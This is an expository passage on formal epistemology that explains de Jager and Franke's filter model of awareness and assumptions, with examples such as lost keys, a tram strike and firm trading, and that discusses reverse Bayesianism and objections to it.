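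Deriving assumptions like these would require a record of the agent's experience and a theory of how people generalise from it. De Jager calls the formation of generalisations a vexed question and avoids it as far as possible. In practice, the modeller has to infer assumptions from behaviour, such as someone taking out a key at one door and knocking at the next.

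## How becoming aware changes earlier beliefs

Pat's question about the car changed only Walt's awareness. Most sentences also give information, so the hearer has two things to take in. De Jager therefore models hearing a sentence as two updates, one after the other. For the filter, Franke and de Jager define them as follows, where φ is the sentence:

1. Every atomic formula in φ joins the agent's vocabulary Q, and any assumption about it disappears. The entertained set W_α grows to a set W_α′, or stays the same.
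2. The agent removes from the information set σ every state in W_α′ where φ is false.

In symbols, the second step is

σ′ = σ \ {w ∈ W_α′ : φ is false in w},

and the new belief set is σ′ ∩ W_α′. The states that drop out of σ remain in W_α′, because the agent has now considered and rejected them. States outside W_α′ stay in σ whether φ is true there or not.

Suppose Walt has checked only his pocket, and Pat tells him that the keys are not in the car. The first step adds the car state to his belief set {nail, phone}, and the second removes it. He ends up with the same belief set, but he now explicitly believes, on Pat's word, what he had only assumed before.

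### Questions and "might"

A question gives no information, but it can change beliefs through the first step alone. Other prompts can do the same. Franke and de Jager point out that a motorist's horn or a television advertisement for key chains could send someone out to look in the car.

Statements with "might" are harder to explain, because they seem to give information. De Jager starts from a rule by the logician Frank Veltman. If φ is true in at least one state in the hearer's belief set, "might φ" leaves the set unchanged. Otherwise it empties the set, meaning the hearer should object. De Jager applies the rule to the example of Olga, an ornithologist who sees a pale bird in the distance. She considers ducks, herons and ravens but rules out ravens because of the colour, so her belief set is {duck, heron}.

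If someone says "It might be a raven", the rule empties Olga's belief set, and she can object that the bird is white. But "It might be a goose" also empties the set, although she has no reason to rule out a goose and just hadn't thought of one. Putting the awareness step first solves the problem. The goose state enters her belief set, the sentence passes Veltman's test, and she now believes that the bird is a duck, a heron or a goose.

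The awareness step also gives people a reason to make "might" statements, because it lets a speaker raise a possibility without vouching for it. Under Veltman's rule alone, a "might" statement that the hearer accepts changes nothing, so its only use would be to find out whether the hearer objects. The linguist Crone gives a similar explanation of assertions, questions and imperatives that seem to serve no purpose in a conversation. Crone's explanation is that they draw attention to an issue, helped by the hearer's reasoning about what the speaker thinks the hearer believes.

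A hearer who rejects what a sentence says still becomes aware of the possibility it raises. If Olga's flatmate tells her that the bird might be Zeus disguised as a goose, Olga will reject the suggestion, but she will be aware of that possibility from then on.

### How an agent loses what she has learned

The second step removes only entertained states, which causes a problem when the agent later becomes aware of something new. In an example from Franke and de Jager, an agent wonders whether q is true and assumes that p is true without having considered it. She learns that q is true, and then someone mentions p.

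| Moment | Information set σ | Entertained set W_α | Belief set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | all four states | (p, q), (p, ¬q) | (p, q), (p, ¬q) |
| She learns q | (p, q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | (p, q), (p, ¬q) | (p, q) |
| Someone mentions p | (p, q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | all four states | (p, q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) |

In the last row, she no longer believes q because it is false in (¬p, ¬q), one of the states she considers possible. She has received no evidence against q. She did not remove this state when she learned q because she was not entertaining it then.

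Her assumption about p causes this loss of information. If she had assumed nothing about p, all four states would have been in her entertained set from the start, merged into two pairs. Learning q would have removed both states where q is false, and a later mention of p would only have split the remaining pair. Unawareness that consists entirely of merging, as in the lattice, therefore never makes an agent lose information in this way.

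The order in which an agent hears things can also matter. De Jager describes an agent who has considered neither p nor q and assumes that both are false, so she entertains only the state (¬p, ¬q). She is also credulous, meaning that she treats every new state as possible.

| What she hears | Step | States added to B | States removed from B | Resulting belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, then q | awareness of p | (p, ¬q) | none | (¬p, ¬q), (p, ¬q) |
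| | information that p | none | (¬p, ¬q) | (p, ¬q) |
| | awareness of q | (¬p, q), (p, q) | none | (p, ¬q), (¬p, q), (p, q) |
| | information that q | none | (p, ¬q) | (¬p, q), (p, q) |
| "p and q" | awareness of both | (p, ¬q), (¬p, q), (p, q) | none | all four |
| | information that p and q | none | all except (p, q) | (p, q) |

After hearing p and then q, she believes q but no longer believes p. Hearing them in the opposite order would reverse this. If she hears "p and q" as one sentence, she believes both, because she considers all four states before she removes any.

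De Jager gives a case where this is what we want, although it looks like a defect. Let p be "air travel has a smaller carbon footprint than train travel" and q be "Boeing funded the study that found this". Someone who has just read the study announces p, and a second person replies with q. It is then sensible to stop believing p, even though q does not contradict it.

De Jager adds that the two statements have to come from different people. If the first speaker had known about the Boeing funding and thought it undermined the study, he would not have announced the result. A speaker who asserts "p and q" together evidently knows about the funding and stands by the result anyway, so the hearer can reasonably keep believing both.

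When one person says two things in a row, the hearer can often apply the first statement to the states that the second one brought to mind, but this is not automatic. In de Jager's example, a guest says that he is a vegetarian, and the host decides not to offer him steak. The guest then remarks that cows are a kind of vegetable. The host would be unwise to keep believing the first statement.

### What survives

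The awareness step never removes a state from the belief set, and it adds only states that the agent was not entertaining before. If B is the belief set before this step and B′ the one after it, then

B = B′ ∩ W_α.

In the filter, B′ = σ ∩ W_α′ and W_α ⊆ W_α′, so B′ ∩ W_α = σ ∩ W_α = B. So whatever the agent believed before, she still believes on condition that her old assumptions are true. In the first example, she no longer believes q, but she does believe "if p then q". If she finds out that p is true, she will believe q again.

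The outcome is worse for the reader of the Boeing study. When the question of funding comes up, she still believes that air travel has the smaller footprint if Boeing did not pay for the study. Then she learns that Boeing did pay. The conditional remains true throughout her belief set, but only because its condition is false, so she can't use it to compare air travel with trains.

The agent may also be unable to state the condition in full. Suppose the reader has been assuming both that Boeing did not fund the study and that nobody mistyped the figures, and only the funding has come up. She can say "if Boeing didn't fund it, then p", which is true in every state she now considers possible. But it depends on the figures, which she has not thought about, and she could stop believing it as soon as someone mentions them. She would be sure to keep believing a conditional that included both assumptions,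 but she does not yet have the vocabulary for the second. De Jager notes that in some models no formula picks out exactly the states the agent used to entertain.

Separating observations from the conclusions people draw from them might protect beliefs when people become aware of something new. De Jager once lived on a houseboat where the stairway light came on only when two switches were both on. De Jager knew about only one switch, a flatmate knew about only the other, and both thought the light was broken. Learning of the second switch overturns the conclusion "The light is broken" but not the observation "When I turn on my switch, the light stays off." An electrician who heard only the conclusion from both of them would have been misled, but he would have learned from their observations that there were two switches.

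De Jager builds a model on this distinction, in which an agent marks indirect conclusions with "must". If Walt has thought only of the table and the basket, and sees that the table is bare, he concludes that the keys must be in the basket. When he remembers his pockets, he gives up that conclusion but keeps his observation that the table is bare. One exception is "I have looked everywhere", which can follow directly from his observations and still become false when he thinks of another place. De Jager also suspects that the distinction is too idealistic, because people in conversation often state their conclusions as if they were simple facts.

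### Beliefs about the new states

In the filter, the information set already determines which new states enter the belief set. De Jager's more general model has no information set covering states the agent has never considered, so it needs a different method, which has two parts, to determine which new states enter.

The first is a ranking of states by how normal they seem to the agent. For each formula she can now express, she entertains the most normal states where it is true. So when Olga thinks of a goose, she imagines an ordinary goose, not Zeus in the form of one.

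The second is a function f that forms beliefs about the states she has just begun to entertain. If N is the set of these new states and Q′ is her enlarged vocabulary, the awareness step gives

B′ = B ∪ f(N, Q′), where f(N, Q′) ⊆ N.

For example, when Olga first thinks of geese, f adds the goose state to her belief set. If she thinks of crows, f leaves the crow state out because crows are black, though she still entertains it. f cannot add or remove states she was already entertaining, so becoming aware of something can overturn an old belief only by adding states where that belief is false.

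De Jager places one constraint on f. If two new states agree on every letter in Q′, f must accept both or reject both. Otherwise Olga would treat them differently without being able to say how they differed.

The constraint has to use the enlarged vocabulary. Suppose someone says to Olga, "It's a goose or a crow." The goose state and the crow state agree on all her old letters, since the bird is not a duck, a heron or a raven in either of them. Under a constraint that used only those letters, she would have to accept both or reject both. With "goose" and "crow" in her vocabulary she can accept one and reject the other. (De Jager's formula for the update prints the old vocabulary here, but this must be a slip, because the definition of f asks for the new one.)

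Two extreme functions satisfy the constraint automatically. One belongs to a credulous agent, who accepts every new state, and the other to a closed-minded agent, who rejects them all. If the agent in the order example had been closed-minded, hearing p would have left her with no states, because p is false in (¬p, ¬q), the only state in her belief set, and she would not have accepted the new one. She would have had to reject the statement.

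For both extremes, the order in which an agent becomes aware of two things does not matter so long as she learns nothing about either. For other agents it can matter even then, since f may give different results for the same states when they arrive in different batches. De Jager calls this part of the model deficient because it gives almost no guidance on which functions would be reasonable.

### Should information reach the whole background model?

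The loss of information would disappear if we changed the second step. Instead of removing only the entertained states where φ is false, the agent could remove every such state in the background model:

σ′ = σ ∩ {w ∈ W : φ is true in w}

In the first example, learning q would then remove both (p, ¬q) and (¬p, ¬q), so the agent would still believe q after a later mention of p. The order effect would also disappear, because the states she removed would no longer depend on what she had in mind.

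Franke and de Jager consider this alternative and reject it, because observing that q is true differs from hearing someone say so. If you are assuming p, it does not occur to you to ask whether a report of q depends on p. The speaker may also be assuming p, and might not stand by q if p came into question. Suppose someone tells you that if a certain student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. You both take it for granted that the library is open. When you later wonder whether it is, you can't tell what the speaker meant. The speaker could have meant only days when the library is open, or that the student is so keen that she would find a way in even if it were closed.

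This defence works well for testimony. The original rule lets the date change Vera's mind about the spaghetti harvest. Under the alternative rule, as soon as she heard the report she would have removed the state in which it was a joke and there were no trees, so the date would have made no difference.

The defence does not work for observation. Suppose Walt looks in his pocket and finds it empty while assuming, without thinking about it, that it is not raining. The original rule does not remove the state in which it is raining and the keys are in his pocket. It therefore implies that when he notices the rain, he should start wondering again whether the keys are in his pocket, which is absurd. The alternative rule is clearly right in this case.

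So neither rule suits every kind of information. Franke and de Jager keep the original rule and give agents a rough memory of what they have seen and heard, which they can go through again when their awareness grows. Walt would then reapply what he saw in his pocket, while the reader of the Boeing study would not reapply its result. A speaker could even take back her own earlier statement without learning any new fact. The formal theory does not determine which memories an agent should reapply, and de Jager thinks this is too complicated for a formal theory to settle. In practice, people avoid much of the trouble by mentioning the surprising details first.

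### Logics of changing awareness and attention

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues represent changes of awareness for several agents at once. Their models list the actions that may be taking place and specify when each can occur, which letters it adds to or removes from each agent's awareness, and how it changes the facts, if it does. Awareness can therefore shrink as well as grow, and it can depend on the facts. In one of their examples, an action makes an agent aware of p in the states where p is true and leaves the agent's awareness unchanged elsewhere, much as Walt thought of the car only when it chimed.

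An action that only adds letters does not change the accessible states. If Alfred knows who won the football and then reads that there was also a rugby match, he still knows who won the football. Explicit knowledge in this framework never depends on an assumption about an unconsidered topic, so becoming aware of the topic cannot undermine that knowledge. For the same reason, the framework does not explain why Vera changes her mind.

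Hill (2010), in *Awareness Dynamics*, adds operations for changing awareness to an earlier model of agents with limited capacities, and derives logics of awareness change from it. According to a review, Hill studies these changes without any accompanying belief revision. One can also isolate the awareness step in de Jager's system, but that step alone may still overturn a belief. *The dynamics of awareness* (2010) examines changes that come from the agent's own inferences, which it treats as acts that produce information, just as observation and communication do.

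Other logics describe agents who fail to notice what is in front of them. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) takes its main example from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which viewers counted the passes in a video of people playing with a basketball. About half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the game.

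For each atomic formula p, the logic has a formula that means "Ann is paying attention to whether p". When an event reveals several facts at once, Ann learns the ones she is paying attention to, and learns that she was paying attention to them. In the first version of the logic, she learns nothing about the rest. For example, if she was not paying attention to whether there was a gorilla and did not already know, she still does not know afterwards.

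But people who miss the gorilla often believe there wasn't one. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore add default values, which an agent adopts for facts she doesn't attend to. If Ann's default is "no gorilla", she goes from being unsure whether there was a gorilla to being sure there wasn't. She may also believe, wrongly, that she was watching for one.

These defaults resemble the assumptions in the filter, but they concern a different failure. Even if Ann has considered before the video starts whether it will show a gorilla, she can still fail to see the gorilla, whereas Walt had not thought of the car at all. Walt's assumption disappears when Pat asks about the car. But if someone asks Ann whether there was a gorilla, she learns no fact from the question, so in this logic she still believes there was none.

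## Probabilities and decisions under limited awareness

So far, belief has been all or nothing, because a state is either in the belief set or not. But many choices depend on degrees of confidence, such as how likely the agent thinks a tram strike is. A standard decision problem therefore has a set of states, a probability for each state, a set of actions, and a utility for each action in each state, which measures how good the result would be. An action's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. According to decision theory, the agent should choose an action with the highest expected utility.

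De Jager observes that anyone who writes down a decision problem has already chosen what the agent overlooks. An investor's problem may include the failure of each company on her list but not a financial crisis that ruins them all. Standard decision theory has no rule for adding possibilities the agent has overlooked, so it cannot predict what the investor will do once someone mentions a crisis.

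### Filtering a decision problem

De Jager's solution is to filter a richer problem. The background model now has a probability P for every state in W (P no longer stands for possibility sets), together with all the actions and their utilities. These are the probabilities the agent would have if she considered every state, although it is debatable whether such probabilities exist. States that her evidence has ruled out have probability zero. Four operations turn this model into the problem as she sees it:

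1. Condition P on the entertained set, by dividing the probability of each entertained state by P(W_α) and ignoring the other states.
2. Merge entertained states that agree on every formula in Q, and add their probabilities.
3. Drop the actions she has not considered.
4. For each merged state and each remaining action, average the utilities of the states that were merged, weighted by their probabilities.

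If s is a group of merged states and a is an action, the results are

P_α(s) = P(s) / P(W_α)

U_α(s, a) = the sum, over the states w in s, of P(w | s) × U(w, a).

Franke and de Jager apply this to the search for the keys. Suppose the pocket, the nail, the phone and the car each have a background probability of 0.24, and the dishwasher has 0.04. (In their version the fifth place is a sugar jar.) Before the search starts, Walt's probability for the pocket depends on which places he has in mind:

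| Places Walt has in mind | P(W_α) | His probability for the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| pocket, nail, phone | 0.72 | 0.24 / 0.72 = 1/3 |
| the same three and the car | 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.96 = 1/4 |
| all five | 1 | 0.24 |

(The 2008 draft misprints the first denominator as 0.96, though it gives the correct answer of 1/3.) If finding the keys has utility 1 and not finding them has utility 0, the expected utility of looking in a place is the probability that the keys are there. Thinking of the car lowers the expected utility of looking in each of the three old places and adds a fourth place with the same expected utility as the others now have.

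An action may have several possible outcomes even when the state is fully specified. The filter conditions the probabilities of these outcomes on what the agent entertains, and U(w, a) is then the average utility of the entertained outcomes. De Jager's example is an American roulette wheel, which has 38 pockets. A gambler who has never thought of the double zero gives each of the other 37 numbers a probability of 1/37.

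### The commuter and the strike

Consider again the commuter who has not thought about a tram strike. Suppose her background probabilities are as follows, perhaps because drivers prefer to picket in dry weather:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Strike | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Taking the tram has utility 10 if it runs and −20 if it does not, because she would miss an important meeting. Cycling has utility 8 in dry weather and 2 in the rain. While she assumes there is no strike, her probability of rain is 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3. The tram has an expected utility of 10 and the bicycle 4, so she takes the tram.

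When the possibility of a strike occurs to her, the tram's expected utility falls to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 and the bicycle's rises to 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.7, so she cycles. Franke and de Jager measure the value of such a change in awareness by comparing the expected utilities of the new and old choices, both calculated with the new awareness. Here the value is 4.7 − 2.5 = 2.2. It would have been zero if she had still preferred the tram.

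If she had assumed nothing about strikes, all four states would have been in her entertained set from the start, merged into "rain" and "no rain". The tram's utility would then have been about 7.3 in the rain and −3.3 in dry weather, which again makes its expected utility 2.5. She would already have chosen to cycle, unable to explain her reluctance to take trams on dry days. This supports de Jager's view that she is making an assumption. In general, merging states does not change any action's expected utility, because averaging within groups and then across them gives the same result as averaging over all the states. Noticing a new distinction therefore can't by itself give an agent a reason to act differently, although it may prompt her to find out which side of the distinction is true.

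De Jager adds that people could not rely on assumptions unless the states those assumptions exclude usually had a small total probability. If so, a one-in-four chance of a strike is more than people usually overlook, and mentioning an overlooked state is useful mainly when a lot is at stake.

Becoming aware never has negative value on Franke and de Jager's measure, because the agent, once aware, cannot rate her old choice above her new one. But awareness can be a disadvantage when other people are involved. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2007), in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games*, extend the lattice to games and point out that a player cannot react to possibilities she is unaware of, so better-informed players have to adapt to her. For example, if two cars meet in a narrow lane and one driver has not thought of reversing, the other may have to back up.

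### When the filter gives no answer

The filter produces a usable decision problem only under two conditions:

- The entertained set must have positive probability.
- For each action the agent considers, at every entertained state, at least one outcome with positive probability must be entertained.

Walt violates the first condition when his search fails, because conditioning on his three places would then require dividing by zero. His evidence has raised the background probability of the car to 0.24 / 0.28 = 6/7 and that of the dishwasher to 1/7. Pat's question still makes him certain that the keys are in the car. If he also thought of the dishwasher, his confidence would fall only to 6/7, and he would still look in the car first.

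De Jager also requires that if the agent's own vocabulary can describe a background state, she entertains some state that fits the description. Under this requirement, Walt should entertain at least one state in which the keys are in none of his three places. Merging alone would give him this possibility.

The second condition rules out someone who considers flipping a coin but thinks of neither heads nor tails, since there would be no outcomes to average. Thinking of an action usually brings its typical outcomes to mind, but De Jager finds no simple principle that guarantees this and checks the condition separately in each example.

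### Reverse Bayesianism

Learning something in the usual Bayesian way means removing the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest in proportion. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that awareness growth does the opposite. The agent adds states and scales down the old ones in proportion, which keeps the ratios between their probabilities the same. This is reverse Bayesianism. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, state a general version of the principle. If P⁺ gives the agent's probabilities after her awareness grows, then

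P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

for any two basic propositions A and B that she was already aware of, that had positive probability, and that cannot both be true.

The last restriction is necessary. Suppose a tenant wonders whether her rent will rise and whether her new neighbours will be noisy, and then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. A rent rise becomes less probable, because a sale is another way things could turn out, but noisy neighbours may be just as probable as before. The ratio of the two probabilities then changes, even though the tenant has made no mistake.

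Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new states receive. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the answer. In the filter, the background model determines this probability. When the commuter thinks of a strike, the new states get 0.25.

The filter divides the probabilities of the background states the agent already considered by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. But the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions can change. The commuter's probabilities for rain and no rain are 2/3 and 1/3 at first, a ratio of 2. Once she considers strikes, they are 0.55 and 0.45, a ratio of 11/9. Conditional on no strike, the ratio is still 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.

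So whether the commuter obeys reverse Bayesianism depends on what counts as the same proposition. In Karni and Vierø's models, an event in the original state space is a set of old states, and the new states lie outside it. On that reading, "rain" still means rain without a strike, and the ratio stays at 2. But if "rain" means rain with or without a strike, as in ordinary speech, the principle fails.

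The ratio changes here because the commuter expects different weather on strike days. If she thought rain twice as likely as no rain on those days too, the ratio would have stayed at 2. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction on the general principle gives the right results, and instead proposes taking account of the attitudes that agents are disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of. The filter's background probabilities can be read as a record of such dispositions, since they include what the commuter would think about the weather on strike days if she considered such days.

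### Counterexamples and replies

Steele and Stefánsson give three counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism:

- **Relativity.** Nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but not the special theory of relativity. Learning of the theory changed their relative confidence in the two answers.
- **The surprise party.** You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. An affair then becomes less probable relative to their just being friends.
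- **The film.** You are going to a cinema that shows only French and German films, and wonder whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the language might be too difficult for you. You know the owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

One possible reply is that the propositions are not the same before and after, so that "the speed of light is constant" means something different to a physicist once she knows of relativity. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, because from the physicist's own point of view the question has not changed. The commuter's case supports them, because she needs to know how likely she is to get wet, and rain will make her just as wet on a strike day.

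They then consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which says that the agent's old probabilities should equal her new probabilities conditional on the proposition that covers just the old possibilities. For the commuter, this proposition is "there is no strike". The filter always satisfies this principle. The enlarged entertained set W_α′ contains W_α, so conditioning on W_α′ and then on W_α gives the same result as conditioning on W_α alone. This is the probabilistic version of the fact that an agent keeps her old beliefs on condition that her old assumptions are true.

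Awareness Rigidity allows the ratios to change in the first two examples, where the agent gains possibilities she had left out. But Steele and Stefánsson reject it because of the film example. Before you thought about difficulty, you assumed neither that the language was simple nor that it was hard, so the new question only splits your old states. The old possibilities still cover every case, so the principle requires the probability of a thriller to stay the same. The film is therefore a counterexample to the filter as well.

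A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could divide the change into two steps. First you become aware of the question of difficulty, which leaves the ratios as they were. Then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be spontaneous and hard to justify. But in the film example, it clearly comes from applying what you already knew about the owner to a question you had not asked before. Franke and de Jager's agents do something similar when they go back over what they have seen and heard. The two-step reply therefore works better than Steele and Stefánsson allow. However, it means that Reverse Bayesianism describes only an intermediate stage, while your choice of whether to go to the cinema depends on the final probabilities.

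In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth differently, into two stages. The agent first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to cover it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can formulate a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism and argues that awareness growth consists in becoming able to draw finer distinctions. In terms of the filter, all awareness growth would be splitting. This fits the film well, but it does not allow for an assumption like Walt's that the keys are not in the car.

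### Discoveries that rule out old states

Tada (2026), in *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness*, objects to reverse Bayesianism for a different reason. Suppose an agent considers it possible that there is an intruder and the dog is silent. She then realises that this dog always barks at intruders. The state with an intruder and a silent dog must now have probability zero, so the ratio of its probability to that of any state that remains possible falls to zero.

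The filter handles this in its usual two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the question of whether the dog always barks at intruders, and then learns that it does. Karni and Vierø's approach can also handle it, because *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalises the 2013 result so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states the agent previously thought possible. Tada's criticism therefore applies to the original theory but not to this later version.

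Tada's own model has no probabilities. An agent's framework of theories, technologies and institutions determines which states she can describe and which actions she can take. She predicts a single outcome for each combination of state and action. If the outcome is different, she adopts a richer framework that predicts it correctly. Tada's main example is cholera, which many people in the nineteenth century thought spread through the air. This theory implied that workers in badly affected areas should have caught it, but the physician John Snow observed workers who had not.

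Tada proves that if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent eventually stops revising her framework. The proof depends on two assumptions:

- Whenever a prediction fails, some richer framework would have got it right.
- Once a framework predicts an outcome correctly, all richer frameworks do too.

As printed, the second assumption is stronger and would apply even to the framework that failed, but the proof needs only the version given here. The theorem follows almost immediately, because there are only finitely many combinations of state and action to get wrong, and the agent never gets one wrong again after correcting it. But the second assumption is doubtful, because a new theory can fail where the old one succeeded. The agent may also keep making wrong predictions about combinations she never encounters.

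In this model, awareness grows only after a prediction fails. That might explain why a company is slow to change. Kodak built a digital camera in 1975 but went bankrupt in 2012. Tada suggests that Kodak saw digital photography as a low-quality niche and had no reason to reconsider while film was still selling. The model fits Pat's question less well, because the question could have made Walt think of the car before his search had failed.

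### Trade between people who overlook different things

When two people have different vocabularies, they may disagree about what something is worth, and each may think a trade benefits them. To study this, Heifetz and colleagues replace the lattice's possibility sets with probabilities. At each state, an agent has a probability distribution over a single space and assigns no probability, not even zero, to events the agent is unaware of.

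In their example, the owner of a firm is considering selling it. The firm is worth 100 dollars if sales are high and 80 if they are low. A new invention would raise its value by 20 dollars, and a lawsuit would lower it by 20. High sales, the invention and the lawsuit are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the invention, and the buyer has thought of the invention but not the lawsuit.

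| | Expected value of the firm | Expected gain from trading at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 90 + 10 = 100 | 10 |
| Owner | 90 − 10 = 80 | 10 |
| Either of them, as the other sees it | 90 | 0 |

At a price of 90, both expect to gain. But the buyer thinks the owner considers only sales, values the firm at 90 and is indifferent about selling. The owner likewise thinks the buyer considers only sales, values the firm at 90 and is indifferent about buying. If both were aware of everything, they would value the firm at 90 + 10 − 10 = 90, and neither would expect to gain.

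In ordinary models, a common prior rules out this kind of trade. An agent's prior is a weighted average of the beliefs the agent might have in different states, and two agents have a common prior if the same distribution is a prior for both. The idea is that their beliefs differ only because their information differs. If one of them is eager to sell, the other should wonder what the seller knows. In the lattice, a prior consists of one distribution for each space, and these must agree when we project a richer space to a poorer one. The owner and the buyer have a common prior in this sense. They also have common certainty that both are willing to trade, meaning that each is certain of it, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on.

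A common prior therefore no longer rules out trades in which both agents expect to gain. But Heifetz and colleagues prove that it still rules out common certainty that both expect to gain. Suppose the lattice is finite, the common prior gives positive probability to every belief an agent might have, and x is less than y. Then it can't be common certainty that one agent expects the value to be at most x and the other expects it to be at least y. In the example, each agent expects to gain but thinks the other does not.

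Any transaction fee, however small, therefore rules out common certainty that both are willing to trade. If each side had to pay one dollar, the buyer would expect the owner to refuse to sell the firm for 89, because the buyer thinks the owner values it at 90.

A common prior still rules out some disagreements. If it gives positive probability to a situation where each agent's probability for some event is common certainty, those probabilities must be equal. The owner and the buyer therefore cannot openly disagree about how likely high sales are. The result does not apply to the lawsuit, because the buyer has no probability for it.

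### Do the traders make assumptions?

Franke and de Jager remark that the traders behave as if they believed certain favourable or unfavourable things would not happen, although the model does not include any such beliefs. Using the filter to represent these beliefs as assumptions reproduces all the values in the example. The firm's expected value is 100 if the buyer assumes there will be no lawsuit, and 80 if the owner assumes there will be no invention. Someone who assumed both would value it at 90, which is the value each trader thinks the other assigns.

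If the buyer merged states with and without a lawsuit and averaged the firm's value across them, the firm's expected value would fall by 10, to 90. Merging in the same way would raise the owner's valuation to 90, and neither party would expect to gain from the trade. So the trade depends on the firm's value in a state whose description omits the lawsuit. Heifetz and colleagues set this value directly and explicitly allow it to differ from the values in the richer states that project to it.

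Franke and de Jager are therefore right about how the traders behave. The lattice cannot include an assumption that there will be no lawsuit, but the firm's value in the poorer space has the same effect. Heifetz and colleagues could reply that this value is what the firm seems worth to someone who has never thought of lawsuits. That describes the buyer reasonably well, but it does not explain why the buyer ignores the cost of a lawsuit instead of somehow allowing for it.

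Schipper's theory of awareness-dependent expected utility, also based on the lattice, identifies unawareness from an agent's choices. An event is "null" for an agent if changing what an option yields when the event happens never affects the agent's preferences. An event with probability zero is null, but its negation is not. In this theory, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null.

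In the filter model, by contrast, a buyer who assumes that there will be no lawsuit cares only about what a contract pays when there is no lawsuit. By Schipper's test, this buyer would look like someone who had considered a lawsuit and given it probability zero. To tell the two apart, we would have to mention a lawsuit and see whether the buyer still offered the same price.

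## What the background model represents

In the commuter's background model, a strike had a probability of 0.25 before she had ever thought of one. The filter needs such probabilities, or at least an information set that covers states the agent has never thought of. It is unclear whose opinion these probabilities represent, and de Jager's dissertation gives a different answer in each of three places.

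De Jager remarks in a footnote that "reality" in these models is only the state of attention of one more agent, the modeller. On this reading, W is the modeller's view, wider than Walt's but still limited. The philosopher Richard Bradley allows the same reading in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). De Canson quotes Bradley's description of a background set of propositions, which may contain every possibility or only those the modeller can conceive of.

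The chapter on decisions instead treats the background probabilities as the beliefs the agent would have if she paid proper attention to everything. When de Jager introduces the filter, σ represents reliable information that the agent already has but interprets through her assumptions. As she drops assumptions, her beliefs come closer to what the information supports.

The modeller's view explains where the set W comes from, so it is compatible with either of the other two readings, full attention or reliable information. Those two are competing explanations of σ and P, which describe the agent's relation to the states in W.

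### Lost keys and an undiscovered disease

All three readings work for Walt. The modeller knows about cars and dishwashers. Walt would have an opinion about the car if someone asked him, and what he has seen so far does not rule out the car.

Suppose a doctor in 1940 has a patient with a disease that nobody will describe until 1980. A historian modelling the doctor today can include the disease in W, but a colleague modelling her in 1940 could not have, and might have concluded that she had thought of everything. Steele and Stefánsson give a real example. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some saw importing coal as a viable alternative, and nobody compared how the two would affect the climate. We can include that effect in a model of the 1904 decision, but our models of our own decisions leave out whatever nobody has thought of yet.

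The full-attention reading is harder to apply to the doctor. To consider the disease, she would have to get the concept from some source. She would also learn how common the disease is if that source were a 1990 medical textbook, but she would learn almost nothing else from a colleague's one-sentence description. Her beliefs would differ between the two cases, and neither set is a better candidate for what she "would believe" if she considered the disease.

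The background model works better if it represents reliable information, because what the doctor's examinations rule out depends on how diseases affect the body, not on which diseases she has heard of. Suppose the patient has a rash, which the new disease never causes. Removing every state in which he has the disease would be wrong, because she has no evidence about its symptoms. The modeller can avoid this by including states where the disease does cause a rash, which her observations do not rule out. If someone then describes the disease to her in a sentence, the filter correctly implies that she will consider it possible.

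However, her observations give her no reason to consider the disease 5 per cent likely rather than 50 per cent. The all-or-nothing filter therefore works better for new concepts than the probabilistic version.

### The objection from missing concepts

The doctor's case leads to a general objection to the filter:

1. Becoming aware of a possibility changes the entertained set but not σ or P. The model therefore fixes what an agent will believe about a possibility before she has thought of it.
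2. If σ and P describe the agent, some fact about her at the earlier time must make their values correct.
3. When she lacks the concept, there is no such fact.
4. The model therefore attributes beliefs to her that do not exist.

The first premise is true by construction. Someone who takes the modeller's view might reject the second and treat the values as predictions of what the agent will come to believe. But a prediction needs some basis, and if nothing about the doctor in 1940 favours one probability over another, the modeller is guessing how somebody will later explain the disease to her.

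The third premise is plausible only for missing concepts. De Jager quotes Stalnaker on propositions "taken for granted only because they are not noticed". Stalnaker observes that a person often needs only to think of a riddle's solution to see that it is correct. This works because the person already has whatever is needed to recognise the answer. Walt can judge the car as a hiding place as soon as Pat mentions it, but the doctor could not judge the new disease just by hearing its name.

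### Attitudes the agent already has

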